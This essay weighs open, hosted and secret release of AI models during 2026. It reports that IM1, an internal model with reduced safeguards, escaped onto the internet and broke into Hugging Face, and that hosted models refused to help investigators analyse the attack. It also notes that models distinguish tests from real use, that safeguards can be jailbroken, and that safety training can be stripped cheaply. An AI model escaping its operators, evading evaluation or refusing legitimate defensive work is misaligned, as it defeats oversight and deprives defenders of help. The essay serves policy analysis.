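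Some groups may have to wait longer than these figures for a model they can use, because a model that anyone can download may be too large for most people to run. The developer of Kimi K3, an earlier version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for it, which a government can afford but a small hospital cannot. A smaller open model, or a larger one hosted by a cloud company, may serve the hospital well enough, but someone still has to set it up. A four-month benchmark lag may therefore mean four months for a state agency and much longer for the defenders with the least money.

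### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, between 9 and 13 July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several groups of the company's servers. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

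Hugging Face staff had to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what had happened. They first gave the records to leading models from commercial providers, but the records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records inside the company. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a later account identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable.

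Commey recounts that in August OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to IM1, a secret research model that it used only internally and was testing for hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Hosted models had refused to help investigate the attack, and the investigators used an open model instead.

The incident is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct defenders when they most need help, but weak evidence of how often this happens, because it is a single case and nobody ran the same investigation with a hosted model whose safeguards were relaxed. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models, although the company wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

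Vetted access might have solved the problem. Anthropic's programme from October covers the analysis of malicious software, but it aims to decide on applications within two days, so a company would have to apply before it needed help. Commey suggests an emergency mode in which a provider relaxes its safeguards for investigators it has already identified and records what they do. A developer could also give such investigators a copy of the model to run themselves, without releasing it publicly. Hugging Face needed a model under its own control. GLM-5.2 met that need because it was open, but a gated download would have met it too.

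### Casual misuse and capable adversaries

Full release offers the least protection against casual attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks. Z.ai's next model had some safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product, so the comparison needs an outside check, but Claude's better result is what one would expect, since only Anthropic can add filters outside the model.

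Removing safeguards from open weights is also cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Even so, Commey argues that removable safeguards are worth including, because someone acting on impulse may not bother to remove them. His model assumes that they deter 62% of casual misuse and make the AI system 13% less useful to defenders. Both figures are guesses, and his comparison of safeguarded and unrestricted release depends largely on them.

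Full secrecy gives casual attackers nothing, and hosted access gives them little unless they find a jailbreak. The differences are smaller for capable adversaries, who can distil a hosted model, steal a secret one or, after some months, download an open one. Partial openness can slow them down but not keep them out for long, and it may slow a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software even more. When a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model no longer affects what that state can do, so restriction has to be justified by the threat from casual attackers and the risk of irreversible losses.

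### Checking and recall

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model as closely as they like. AISI says that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, requires access to the weights. With hosted access, outsiders can test how a model behaves, on terms the developer sets, but can't examine what happens inside it. With full secrecy, they depend on what the developer tells them, as biologists do with Isomorphic's IsoDDE.

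A check on an open model applies only to the version that was checked. Toh and Jain point out that users can fine-tune a released model, merge it with others, connect it to tools and upload the result, and that nobody has to test the new version before people use it. The many systems people build from an open model are therefore hard to track, even though the original is easy to inspect when it is released.

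A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights. This option has become more valuable because tests before release have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before release.

Recalling a model harms its users. After the US order in June, Fable 5's customers lost access to it for more than two weeks because of a dispute they had no part in. AISI lists as one benefit of open weights that a provider cannot change or retire a model its users depend on. A hospital might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that will still be available next year.

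### Concentration of power

Hosted access lets one company decide who may use a powerful tool and watch what they do. Commey notes that it also protects the company's subscription income and its control over products that others build on the model. The company keeps these benefits even if the restriction does nothing for security, so it may restrict more than is good for society. A company can also publish too much, because open weights can undercut a competitor's product or turn the publisher's technology into a standard, while other people suffer the harm from any misuse.

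Governments can take over a developer's power to decide who uses a model, as well as limit it. In June 2026, American officials approved OpenAI's customers for GPT-5.6 Sol one by one. They could do this only because OpenAI hosted the model instead of releasing it for anyone to download.

Open weights spread power, but unevenly, because the groups with the most chips and staff gain the most from them. Full secrecy concentrates power more than any other option. A developer that uses a secret model for its own research, or to search other people's software for flaws, gains an advantage that outsiders may not know exists.

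### Keeping the strongest models inside

By late 2026 the largest developers were discussing full secrecy as a serious option. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

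The argument for secrecy is that a developer who cannot control a model should not release it to millions of people. Vetting customers does not help when the danger comes from the model rather than from its users. An internal model also has no customers who might leak access or distil it, and the developer can still release it later if it finds a way to make it safe.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence against relying on internal-only use as a safeguard. IM1 was internal-only, and it still got onto the internet and into another company's systems. Anthropic said in its response to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A developer that stops selling a model but keeps using it for its own work still runs much of the risk, and fewer outsiders can notice when something goes wrong. Losing the income from sales also gives the developer a reason to use the model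 more intensively inside the company.

Secrecy also gives outside defenders no head start. If open models with the same abilities appear within a year or so, defenders and attackers will get those abilities at the same time. A secret model that finds flaws in other people's software can help them only if the developer reports those flaws, which is already a small step towards partial openness. Secrecy is easiest to justify for a model that its own developer cannot control, as a pause of stated length with outside inspectors. Permanent secrecy is harder to justify because the public would have to trust a company that has said its own product is too dangerous to sell.

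### Added risk

Much of the disagreement about release is about what to compare a model with. Seger and colleagues looked mainly at what the most capable models could do. According to Toh and Jain's summary, the group recommended against unrestricted release of such models and proposed staged release and gated access, which they thought would preserve many of the aims of open source. Their case is strongest for a model that is well ahead of all others, because its developer cannot undo a mistaken release.

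In Commey's summary, Kapoor and colleagues judge an open model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with its substitutes. They argue that its benefits and harms both arise because users can customise it and its developer can barely monitor them. A developer therefore cannot remove the harms of open weights while keeping the benefits.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A model far ahead of its substitutes adds a lot of risk, so both arguments favour withholding it. As substitutes appear, the added risk falls and the case for restriction weakens. On this reasoning, Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos Preview in April, but had much less reason to withhold an equally strong model once anyone could download GLM-5.3.

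The test is hard to apply, though. A substitute that works for one group may be useless to another, since a state agency can run a model that needs 64 chips but a teenager cannot. The standard also shifts with every release, so ten developers in a row could each truthfully say they had added little, even if the tenth model was far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Comparing each release with what was available two years earlier, as well as with what is available now, would show the accumulated change.

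The test also doesn't settle who has to produce the evidence. A 2024 US government report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that officials monitor the risks, which in effect leaves the burden of proof with those who want restrictions. Özcan and colleagues would place it on the developer, who could publish a more capable model only after showing that its risks were under control. They rightly warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. But there would also be no such misuse if the danger were small, and a developer can hardly prove that nobody will ever misuse a released model.

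### Who should decide

Each developer currently decides for itself how openly to release its models. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The more cautious company then puts itself at a disadvantage and may not prevent any harm.

Toh and Jain propose that regulators assign each AI system to one of three tiers. Systems for learning would be open to everyone, including anonymous users, and developers could publish their weights. Systems for research and business would require registration and identity checks, with stricter checks for more capable systems. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and nobody could publish the weights of those systems.

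A system's tier would depend on its abilities, how independently it acts, how serious its errors could be, its purpose, and its safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply. A tutoring program that could also act for long periods without supervision would therefore move to a higher tier, regardless of how its developer described it.

Toh and Jain consider three kinds of decision-maker. Developers can act quickly, but nobody verifies their judgement. Legislatures have authority but work slowly and set coarse thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that certifies a system's tier using published tests. This body would have no subscription revenue to protect, and applicants would know the criteria in advance, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

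The proposal is weakest across borders. An American institute could keep an American model in the top tier, and a few months later a Chinese company could publish a similar one. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body modelled on the one that maintains the internet's technical protocols. But companies follow internet protocols because their products would not connect otherwise. A developer gains nothing comparable from accepting a restriction that its competitors ignore, so the standard would need to be backed by treaties or trade rules.

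A regulator could also impose a lighter requirement. Commey proposes that before any release or restriction, a developer state which groups it expects to delay, what substitutes each group has, and what protection defenders will put in place by when. The decision would be reopened if new foreign weights became available, running costs fell sharply, or the promised fixes were not delivered. Officials would not have to choose anyone's customers. Under this proposal, Anthropic would have had to say in April how many flaws it expected its partners to fix, and the Commerce Department would have had to say in June which attackers it thought its order would stop.
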